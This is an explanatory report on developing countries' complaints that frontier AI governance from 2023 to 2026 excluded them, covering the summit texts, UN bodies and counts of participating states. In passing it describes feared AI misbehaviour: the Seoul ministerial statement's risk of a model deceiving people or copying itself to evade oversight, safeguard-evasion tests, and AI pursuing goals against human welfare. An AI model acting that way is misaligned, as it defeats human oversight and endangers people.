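# Developing-Country Critiques of Frontier AI Governance as Exclusionary, 2023–2026

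## What frontier AI governance is and who takes part in it

Frontier AI governance means the rules, voluntary commitments and institutions by which governments and companies try to manage the most capable general-purpose AI models. It became a subject of international negotiation in 2023, after OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew governments' attention to the most powerful systems. Earlier international agreements, such as the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, covered AI in general and contained little about the particular dangers of those systems. Since then, most of the negotiation has been among a fairly small number of states. Developing countries, meaning the states that act together in the United Nations as the Group of 77 and China, have objected that they have little say.

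### The models and who builds them

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted by BusinessCloud. They also included narrower systems that could do comparable harm. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now, so a rule about frontier AI applies directly only to whoever is ahead at the time.

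Very few frontier AI models are developed outside the United States and China. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 59 notable AI models in 2025 to institutions in the United States, 35 to China and 13 to the rest of the world. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so the figure of 13 probably overstates how much frontier work happens elsewhere. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models, so a handful of firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

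This concentration is much of why governments came to think national rules would not be enough. A company can train a model in California and offer it in Nairobi the same day. Kenya's regulators can set conditions for its use in Kenya, but they have no authority over how the company trained or tested it. The panel points out that even governments with that authority mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The speed of adoption added to the worry, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

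Two terms for more advanced systems come up throughout the debate. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, who runs the leading laboratory Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, however, the US administration told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, though it left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). US documents that use the term may therefore be about any kind of AI.

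### Two tracks since 2023

Governments have discussed frontier AI on two tracks, one for a chosen set of states and one open to all 193 members of the United Nations.

The small-group track consists of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), the OECD and a series of AI summits. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and that October published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. The Bletchley summit followed days later. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the New Delhi summit as a first opportunity for leadership by the "Global South". The summits' focus changed over time. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that the Paris organisers replaced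 "safety" with "action", and that many attendees thought the summit was closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI.

Small governance groups sometimes include developing countries. Whittaker's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit* lists India and China among the 28 signatories, and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, argued at the summit that countries of every size have "equal rights to develop and use AI". A participant was therefore already raising the objection to exclusion at the first summit. The G7, by contrast, consists only of wealthy countries. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used a closed-door lunch with Donald Trump, Emmanuel Macron and about a dozen technology executives to ask for a US-led coalition that would shape international AI rules. No binding commitments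 resulted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

The UN track began in the same fortnight as Bletchley, with the launch of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 27 October 2023, according to a timeline in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. Secretary-General António Guterres appointed its members. The body reported in September 2024, and on 22 September member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly created two standing bodies in August 2025: the Scientific Panel, whose figures appear above, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting for all governments. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from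 El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The two tracks overlap. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific report on AI safety, and 29 nations, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser for one edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who led that edition, also co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Neither track has produced binding global law on frontier AI. The United Nations (2026) says the Dialogue's purpose is to discuss cooperation and share good practice, which falls well short of making rules. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the advisory body when it drafted its report, writes that when states took up the question at the UN in 2024, they had neither the appetite nor the money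 for an ambitious new institution.

### How developing countries act together, and where they differ

Small delegations seldom negotiate alone at the UN. Most developing countries work through the Group of 77, which 77 states founded in 1964 and which now has more than 130 members. China usually aligns with the group but does not count itself a member, hence the name "the Group of 77 and China". The country that chairs the group speaks for all its members, which gives a poor state far more weight than it would have alone, but the common position has to suit countries as different as Singapore and Chad. The 54 states of the African Group coordinate in a similar way, and most of them also belong to the Group of 77.

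BRICS is not part of the UN. Its first five members were Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and it has since admitted others, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. BRICS leaders agree on positions that they can then take into UN negotiations. At least one member, Russia, does not belong to the Group of 77.

On AI these states share a grievance about procedure and rather less than that on substance. They start from very different places: China builds frontier models and most of the others never will. The General Assembly of September 2026 brought some of the differences out. Amodei had just called on developers to "pace the frontier", that is, to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and several rival laboratory heads had backed the idea. Pakistan supported pacing too, but warned that it "must not become a new form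 of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, report. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI. South Korea's, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub to spread the benefits. (Neither Türkiye nor South Korea is in the Group of 77, and "non-Western" is a poor guide to who counts as a developing country.)

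That same week, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. African and Asian governments joined the Netherlands and other European states in the appeal, but the United States and China did not, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). This suggests that governments can want a larger say in AI governance without wanting weaker rules.

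Some broader evidence suggests that developing countries do not line up behind one power. In *Pragmatic Pluralism* (2026), Aleksei Turobov studied 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024, issued by the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the G20. He concluded that what he calls the global majority rejects a binary choice between the United States and China. But the United States belongs to both APEC and the G20, so a good part of this material does not represent the views of developing countries, and the evidence about them is probably weaker than the number of documents suggests.

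### Three kinds of exclusion

"Exclusion" covers at least three different complaints, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Membership exclusion, the simplest kind, means that a country is not a party to the body or text in which others make the rules. The United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives.

A country's delegates may attend and speak at a meeting and still face agenda exclusion, because the problems they rank first are not under discussion. The Scientific Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile-money platforms in local languages. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not fit the way people in the region use the technology. A two-day meeting spent on biological weapons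 would not address this problem, even if a Kenyan delegate attended. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji argue more generally in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that the dominance of Western states and companies often pushes other countries' priorities aside.

Access exclusion concerns the technology itself. A country faces it when others deny it the chips or models that the rules are about, or have the power to cut it off. If a health ministry runs its patient records through a rented American model, the company can end the service, and so, in effect, can the US government. A model with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download) removes this risk because its producer cannot revoke a copy, but the producer also cannot see or stop misuse. Many governments thus face a choice between proprietary US systems and open-weight Chinese ones, and Chatham House's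 *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) links this dependence to a weak position in setting standards.

Participation in frontier AI governance and access to the technology do not always go together. China signed the declaration at Bletchley and has seats on the Scientific Panel, yet US export controls restrict the advanced chips its companies can buy. A country can also be absent from every summit while its citizens freely use the latest American models. Admission to meetings also does not solve the lack of expertise that the United Nations panel identified. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, are not equipped to assess a frontier model or take a meaningful part in governing one.

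### The choice in July 2026

Within two weeks in July 2026, three quite different models of governance were on offer.

Guterres opened the Geneva Dialogue on 6 July, telling delegates, "For the first time, every country has a seat at the table" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems, common methods of checking risks, and money to build skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The Dialogue cannot compel a company to do any of this, and its claim to authority rests on who takes part.

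Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July. The United States would set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that polices American securities firms under federal oversight, and the industry would pay for most of it. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class". At first, laboratories would submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological danger and attempts to evade safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for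 U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The plan gives other countries a role only at the end, as parties to an international consensus that the American effort would ideally prompt.

Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency that could block a release from the agency's first day. But the two agreed on the question that matters most to developing countries, which is who sets the terms for a body with international reach. They and a third industry leader wanted the United States to do so, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

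Xi Jinping presented China's model in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a day after 29 states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged all countries to encourage open source, called for a global framework by consensus, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also wanted AI to stay under human control at all times, so the Chinese and American proposals do not divide into one for development and one for safety. He criticised countries that overstretch "national security" in AI, very likely referring to US export controls.

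Only Hassabis's plan had a detailed procedure for holding back a dangerous model, and it was also the one that gave developing countries no part at the start. In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Emrys Schoemaker (2026) links it to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals that admits members according to their geopolitical alignment. Schoemaker treats the two as a single offer of access on Washington's terms. That goes beyond what Hassabis wrote, since he set no such condition and hoped that everyone would have access to the benefits. Schoemaker's point about bargaining power is harder to dismiss. Europe can at least use its market and ASML, the Dutch company that alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, while a state with neither can only choose which power to depend on.

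Schoemaker thinks the UN matters because a government can take part there without first choosing a bloc. However, the UN was not separate from the other offers. Guterres was also in Shanghai on 17 July, where he repeated that every nation needs a seat at the table and called WAICO the "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023 (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*).

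Whether a poor country has to pick a patron depends partly on whether cheap open models stay good enough to build on or frontier models pull permanently ahead, a technical question nobody has settled. If open models stay good enough, neighbouring states can pool money and computing power and bargain as a group, as Schoemaker favours. The Scientific Panel leaned towards open models in November 2026. In a brief that Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported on the eve of an AI safety summit in Barbados, the panel advised that countries can adapt open models to local needs at modest cost, and that the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models remain uncertain.

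## The count of countries left out

Complaints about membership exclusion usually cite the UN advisory body's figure of 118 countries outside all seven initiatives. People who repeat the figure tend to omit the conditions in the note under the chart, some of which are important.

The body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominees, according to the UN. They served in a personal capacity, so their findings did not commit their governments. Their interim report, published in December 2023, set out five principles for any new international institution, the first of which was that AI governance should include and benefit everyone. It also listed seven functions such institutions might perform, from building scientific consensus to holding states to account. In the consultations that followed, according to the UN's final report, people asked for a more detailed map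 of existing efforts and their gaps, and the count of countries left out was part of the response.

### How the body counted

The body chose seven initiatives that governments had taken outside the UN and across more than one region. Two were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, a forum of large rich and developing economies. Two more were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI between 2022 and 2024, and the 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a forum led by France and Canada. The other three were a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the ministerial declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit.

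A country counted as a party if its government had endorsed the text in question. Belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough on its own. On that basis the 193 UN members divide like this, with the last column multiplying the first two:

| Initiatives joined | Countries | Places filled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
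| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 211 |

Governments filled 211 of 1,351 possible places, seven for each of 193 countries, or a little under 16%. Seven countries held 49 of the filled places, nearly a quarter. Of the 75 countries with any place, 44 had only one or two.

The countries left out are concentrated in Africa (48 of 54), Asia and the Pacific (44 of 54), and Latin America and the Caribbean (25 of 33). Only one of 23 countries in Eastern Europe was missing, and none of the 29 in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. The six African countries included are very likely Egypt (through the OECD principles), Senegal (GPAI), South Africa (the G20), and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed at Bletchley.

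### Testing the figure

The seven countries in every initiative are the members of the G7, which is partly an artefact of the sample. It includes a G7 statement that only G7 members can be party to, so no other country could score more than six. Two did score six, almost certainly Australia and Türkiye, judging by the membership lists. Without the G7 statement, nine countries are in all the remaining initiatives, and governments fill 204 of 1,158 possible places. The number of countries in none stays at 118, because every G7 member is also in other initiatives.

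The Council of Europe convention distorts the count more. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that all 46 Council members, nearly all of them European, took part in the drafting. That alone gives Andorra and San Marino a place each, and it explains why only one Eastern European country is absent, presumably Belarus. The African Union's continental AI strategy does not count for its members, because the body left out regional texts. Calling the convention interregional is defensible, since eleven states from outside the Council also helped to negotiate it. Five of those were Latin American, but none was African or from South or Southeast Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Removing the convention from the sample would add at most 21 countries to the 118, since only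 21 had a single place, and a fair number of those added would probably be small European states.

The rule about regional unions affects Africa far more than Europe. All 27 EU members already count as included through the Council of Europe, so crediting them with what the EU signed would not shorten the list of missing countries. The African Union, however, became a member of the G20 in 2023. Crediting its members with the G20 principles would take all 48 missing African countries off the list and reduce the total from 118 to 70. That would be generous, because the G20 adopted the principles four years before the African Union joined, and a single shared seat gives more than fifty governments little say.

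The body's sample left out everything the UN had produced, and this affected the count far more than any other choice. The omitted texts were UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on capacity building. All of UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation, and the Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Including any one of the three would have reduced the number of countries left out to roughly zero. The body had a decent reason to exclude them, since it wanted to know how representative the forums outside the UN were, but its figure therefore applies only to those forums. The report's summary claims more broadly that international conversations about AI governance left out whole parts of the world, which is hard to reconcile with a UNESCO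 text that nearly every government negotiated and adopted.

For frontier AI, the count of 118 countries left out is probably too low. The OECD and G20 principles are older than ChatGPT and, like the GPAI declaration and the Council of Europe convention, deal with AI in general. Only the G7 statement and the two summit declarations are about the most capable models. Twenty-eight governments signed at Bletchley, and Mexico and New Zealand joined at Seoul, which leaves about 160 countries party to none of the three.

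A place in the table is also weak evidence of influence. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all count as parties to the Council of Europe convention because they helped to draft it. Okolo and Raji report that none of them had signed it by July 2025. According to Natorski, states held the most sensitive part of that negotiation in private because the United States did not want their positions made public. An OECD government representative told Natorski that the chairman steered the talks on the 2019 principles towards something the United States could accept. Brazil and Egypt later adhered to those principles as non-members, and each counts the same as the United States in the table. Okolo and Raji object to this kind of inclusion, in which governments sign texts "after they have been drafted". On that view, even the 211 filled places overstate how widely states shared the work.

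A count of countries gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. The 118 countries left out are home to well under half of the world's people, because China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria all have at least one place. China appears to have only two places, Bletchley and the G20, while India has four, so a country does not have to be poor to be on the margin of these groups.

The regional pattern remains after these adjustments. If the count is limited to non-UN texts, no adjustment gives most governments in Asia and the Pacific or in Latin America and the Caribbean a place in any of those texts, and the only one that raises Africa's representation does so by counting a shared seat. The count supports the claim that the non-UN forums were mostly European and North American, with a few large or rich partners, but not the claim that 118 countries had no say in AI governance anywhere.

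### Later counts

The groups have grown since. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, on Natorski's count, and the declaration of the New Delhi summit a year later had 88 signatories. Only 75 countries had a place in the advisory body's table. If all 88 signatories are UN members, at least 13 of them must therefore have come from the bottom row, and a new count that included New Delhi would give 105 at most. (It would also leave at least 105 governments that did not sign in New Delhi.)

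Existing texts have also gained support. By 2024 the OECD principles had 47 adherents, nine of them from outside the organisation. The Hiroshima AI Process has a Friends Group of 54 states, including Laos, Vietnam, Kenya and Nigeria, plus the European Union. These governments support a process whose principles and code of conduct the G7 had already written. The advisory body had expected such growth but doubted that it would bring representation fast enough to keep up with the spread of AI.

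The Paris statement had twice as many supporters as the Bletchley Declaration, but the United Kingdom and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, refused to sign it. Natorski attributes their refusal to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), compiled by a Beijing team under Yi Zeng, provides a second participation count. It covers 40 countries and five occasions: the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, two texts from summits on military AI, and the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. Six countries took part in all five: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Once the sample contains no G7 text, three G7 members drop out of the top group, and Singapore and South Korea join it. Fifteen of the 40 countries signed neither the Bletchley nor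 the Seoul declaration, including Sweden, Norway and Poland as well as Malaysia, Peru and South Africa. Small summits therefore left out many rich countries too, although the EU signed at Bletchley in its own right.

South Africa is the only African country in the index, which leaves out Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda even though all three signed at Bletchley. The index is therefore a poor measure of how far developing countries are missing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a China-based report that Zeng co-led, nevertheless cites the six alongside the 118 as evidence for a UN-centred system.

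The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) describes a database of 734 AI policy instruments, such as strategies, government programmes, laws and voluntary commitments, from 78 countries and regional organisations. The "Global South" share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024. That is a real change, but the definition includes China and Singapore, and sub-Saharan Africa accounts for only 15 of the 734 entries, against 131 for the United States. Adopting a national AI policy, as Rwanda did in 2023, also doesn't give a government a seat in international forums or any influence over what the G7 asks of OpenAI.

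### The case for keeping the group small

Before the Bletchley summit, Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* set out why officials in rich countries preferred to talk among themselves. Smaller groups of more similar countries reach agreement faster. Most of the danger comes from the few countries that host leading developers, so an agreement among them may remove much of it. Rules that begin in a small group can also spread. Other countries imitated the EU's data protection law, and a minimum corporate tax that started in the OECD and the G20 grew to include more than 130 countries.

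The fullest defence of limiting participation is a policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written shortly before the Paris summit. It proposes two tracks. Track 1 would negotiate on the governance of advanced AI, and a country would qualify through its AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its experts or its regulation. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with a much wider range of participants. The memo names 16 possible members of Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes developing countries, but none from Africa or Latin America. Kenya is absent, although it belonged to the network of AI safety institutes.

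Velasco and colleagues argue that universal membership would make the summits more complicated and less focused, and that poorer countries already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They also want the summits to take in views from the "Global South" and stay in regular contact with the UN. But their Track 1 would hold most of the power. Its members would choose the host of each summit, and only they could bid. Hosting would rotate between regions where feasible, but with the 16 names above, neither Africa nor Latin America would have a candidate. Leading AI companies would also sit in Track 1, at least as observers, so Google could attend meetings that excluded Brazil.

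The record partly supports the argument that small groups act faster. The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct within its first year. At the Seoul summit, governments got companies to promise safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. The UN took almost three years to go from appointing its advisory body to holding the first meeting of the Global Dialogue. But the small groups produced voluntary commitments, which are much easier to agree on quickly than binding ones.

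The argument about frontier developers is stronger, but it does not fit the memo's list. If the group must include the states that can regulate the leading laboratories, it needs the United States, China and perhaps the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Spain is on the list but hosts no frontier laboratory. Once expertise and regulation count as qualifications, choosing Spain over Brazil is a matter of judgement, and excluded countries can reasonably ask who made it.

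Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* offers a looser defence, arguing that many overlapping forums are better than one because the others can continue if one fails. Such a network may well be more resilient, but it does little for representation when the same few countries belong to most of the forums, as in the advisory body's seven.

Adan replies to the case for small groups mainly by arguing that capabilities only a few countries have today will get cheaper and spread. For some dangers, one country's lapse is enough to expose everyone, for example if it lets someone publish a biological design tool that helps in making weapons. A regime that starts small must therefore grow, and countries that had no part in the early drafting may find that its framing works against them, especially if it treats the spread of technology mainly as a risk. Adan also warned that exclusion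 would leave room for China to gather its own coalition. That warning has held up rather well. Natorski reports that between 80 and 100 states took part in a China-led group on AI capacity building even before WAICO was founded.

Adan's historical examples are less convincing. One is the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which OECD members negotiated in the 1990s, and the other is the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which a group of mostly rich countries began signing in 2011. Adan writes that both "seemingly faltered" because their exclusive approach bred mistrust among the countries left out. The mistrust was real, but the decisive opposition came from participants. France walked out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted ACTA down in 2012 after protests across Europe. These cases show that a closed process can lose support at home, but they are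 poor evidence that developing countries can sink an agreement by staying out of it. The minimum tax, one of the examples for the other side, is arguably a better case for Adan. It spread widely, but in 2023 African governments unhappy with the OECD's handling of tax won a General Assembly vote to start work on a UN tax convention instead.

The advisory body took a position between the two. It called selectivity understandable at an early stage, while states are still experimenting and competing over norms, but thought representation matters more as governance matures. Its reasons were partly practical. It argued that groups that leave out most countries make their own goals, such as compatible rules and worldwide safety, harder to reach. It also argued that any absolute prohibition on a use of AI would be enforceable only with global support and monitoring, which is a reason for inclusion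 that doesn't depend on fairness.

Adan also co-wrote the two-track memo with 29 others, though it carries a warning that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. The two positions are partly compatible, since someone can want Kenya at the summit and also want a small group to negotiate about dangerous models. They conflict over the agenda, because under the memo's plan the members of Track 1 would decide what governments discuss about advanced AI, and the countries in Track 2 would have no vote on it.

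## Whose risks set the agenda

Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration, so they cannot complain that the first summit left them out, but they can still object to its topic. Britain called the meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

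### From a definition to a laboratory

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also describes fairness, bias, privacy and data protection as "critically important" and welcomes efforts to address them in existing forums. But the governments' agenda on frontier risk has only two items: building a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and developing policies, tests and public expertise to manage them. The declaration welcomes, in one sentence, policies that could help developing countries build capacity, but it doesn't commit anyone to pay for them.

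A smaller group met on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies at that session, and Singapore was the only member of the Group of 77 among them. In May 2024 the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, began work that November. Its ten members are the Seoul group without Germany and Italy, plus Kenya.

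The other topics dropped off the agenda without a vote once governments had defined the problem as dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Governments then needed a laboratory that could test for those capabilities. Few countries could staff one, and those that could then decided what a good test was.

### Three summit texts

The declarations changed considerably in fifteen months. The counts of states here leave out the European Union, which signed all three texts, and the African Union Commission, which signed in Paris.

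| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that signed | 28 | 27 | 58 |
| Group of 77 members | 11 | 10 | 16 |
| African states | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Frontier risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Thresholds for "severe" risk | Not mentioned |
| Development | One sentence on capacity building | Training, joint research, wider participation | First in the list of priorities |

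The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was the most specific text about danger. In it, ministers named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the Paris summit. They also wanted developing countries to join "efforts and discussions" on the Sustainable Development Goals, but the passages on thresholds do not mention them. China and Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, are not listed in the Seoul statement.

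The Paris statement, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), reverses this emphasis. Its priorities begin with digital divides and go on to market concentration, jobs and energy use. The statement omits the thresholds and gives safety one short paragraph, which praises the two earlier summits and promises further work on information integrity.

The Paris text was more development-minded than Bletchley's, even though the Group of 77's share of signatory states fell from 39% to 28% because so many more European governments joined. France hosted the Paris summit with India as co-chair, and who ran the meeting probably mattered more than how many seats each side had.

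The United States and the United Kingdom had different reasons for refusing to sign. Taken at face value, the United States wanted less regulation of any kind. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Vice President JD Vance told the summit "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*, the objection to "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI seems to have been American. Britain complained that the text was not clear enough in practical terms about global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. That explanation may have been partly diplomatic cover, although Downing Street denied following Washington's lead.

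None of the three texts makes firm commitments on both frontier models and development. The Paris text puts developing countries' priorities first but no longer covers frontier risk.

### Systems already in use

The network's focus has since shifted. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first guide to good practice, described by Britain's AI Security Institute in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is mostly about method, with advice for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance. Members also bring national aims to this technical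 work. The US institute intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to the American standards agency NIST (2026).

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue that all this leaves out the AI that matters most to people in poorer countries. Governments there already use algorithms to allocate welfare, flag children at risk and match job seekers to vacancies. Researchers have documented 234 in Latin America's public sector alone. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. They write that the safety institutes have no mandate to monitor systems after deployment or to measure their effects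 on the people they score.

One of their cases is an audit of a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk. The developers had tried five prediction targets and chose the one the model predicted best, which was whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the model tended to find children who resembled earlier cases. At the threshold that triggered alerts, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities did separate, even though its reported score of 0.94 for ranking children by risk looked excellent. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had left that age group out of the training data. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

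Galdon Clavell and Magaard are auditors who want funders to require audits, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also mistakenly give the network eleven members instead of ten and credit it with the International AI Safety Report, although ministers in Seoul were citing an interim edition months before the network existed. Their claim that the new institutions have no tools for systems in use is slightly too strong, since Singapore's institute published advice in 2026 on testing a whole system, rather than the model inside it, with realistic environments and representative data. But their central point holds, because no welfare ministry has to follow that advice and the network cannot order an audit.

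### The charge of distraction

The unaudited systems are one part of a wider complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm already happening. Some of that harm occurs while companies build the models. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers, and much of this rating and related labelling is done in low-wage countries. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Their labels were meant to help make a model safer, so the safety work itself relied partly on people outside rich countries.

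Developing-country critics complain that developers train and test models mostly on data and languages from outside their countries. Three academic audits that Galdon Clavell and Magaard review found that commercial face and speech recognition services performed much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks.

The charge of distraction holds only if attention and money for AI governance are limited, catastrophic risk takes a large share of them, and that share would otherwise go to present harms. The first condition is obviously true. The second is doubtful for money, since Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at about $10 million. The third has the least support, because some funders and governments were free to pay for audits and mostly chose not to. After the Paris summit moved frontier risk aside, a new fund called Current AI started there with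 $400 million for AI in the public interest. As far as Galdon Clavell and Magaard know, neither Current AI nor any other large funder of AI for development makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants. Brazil's national AI plan sets aside less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion for oversight, or at most about $21 million.

A narrower version of the charge is more convincing. Whoever defines the danger also decides who counts as an expert on it. If the danger is a hidden capability in a frontier model, the company that built the model is indispensable, and ten companies took part in the Bletchley session on testing. But caseworkers and families know the most about a welfare algorithm that overlooks migrant children. The choice of danger matters even if no money changes hands, because it affects whose evidence a government hears first.

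### Reasons of their own

Some African researchers argue that catastrophic risk should concern poorer countries as well as rich ones. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues wrote about systems that can do economically valuable work at or above the human level, which they expected within five to ten years. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group. The paper gives six reasons for concern, and only the last is about losing control of AI.

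The first risk is economic. Many developing countries grow by selling cheap labour, in factories or call centres, and if AI makes that labour unnecessary, companies may move the work back to their home countries. The second is war. Foreign powers already supply drones to the factions in Sudan, and they could also supply more autonomous weapons. The third is surveillance and censorship, which AI can make cheap in countries where courts and data protection are weak. The fourth is manipulation, which may be easier where people trust AI more, and surveys have found higher trust in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries. The fifth is cultural. Training on human ratings appears to have made one OpenAI model's answers markedly more secular than its predecessor's, and Abungu and colleagues doubt that later adjustment with local data can undo such a shift. The sixth is mass death, up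 to human extinction, if AI pursues goals that conflict with human welfare.

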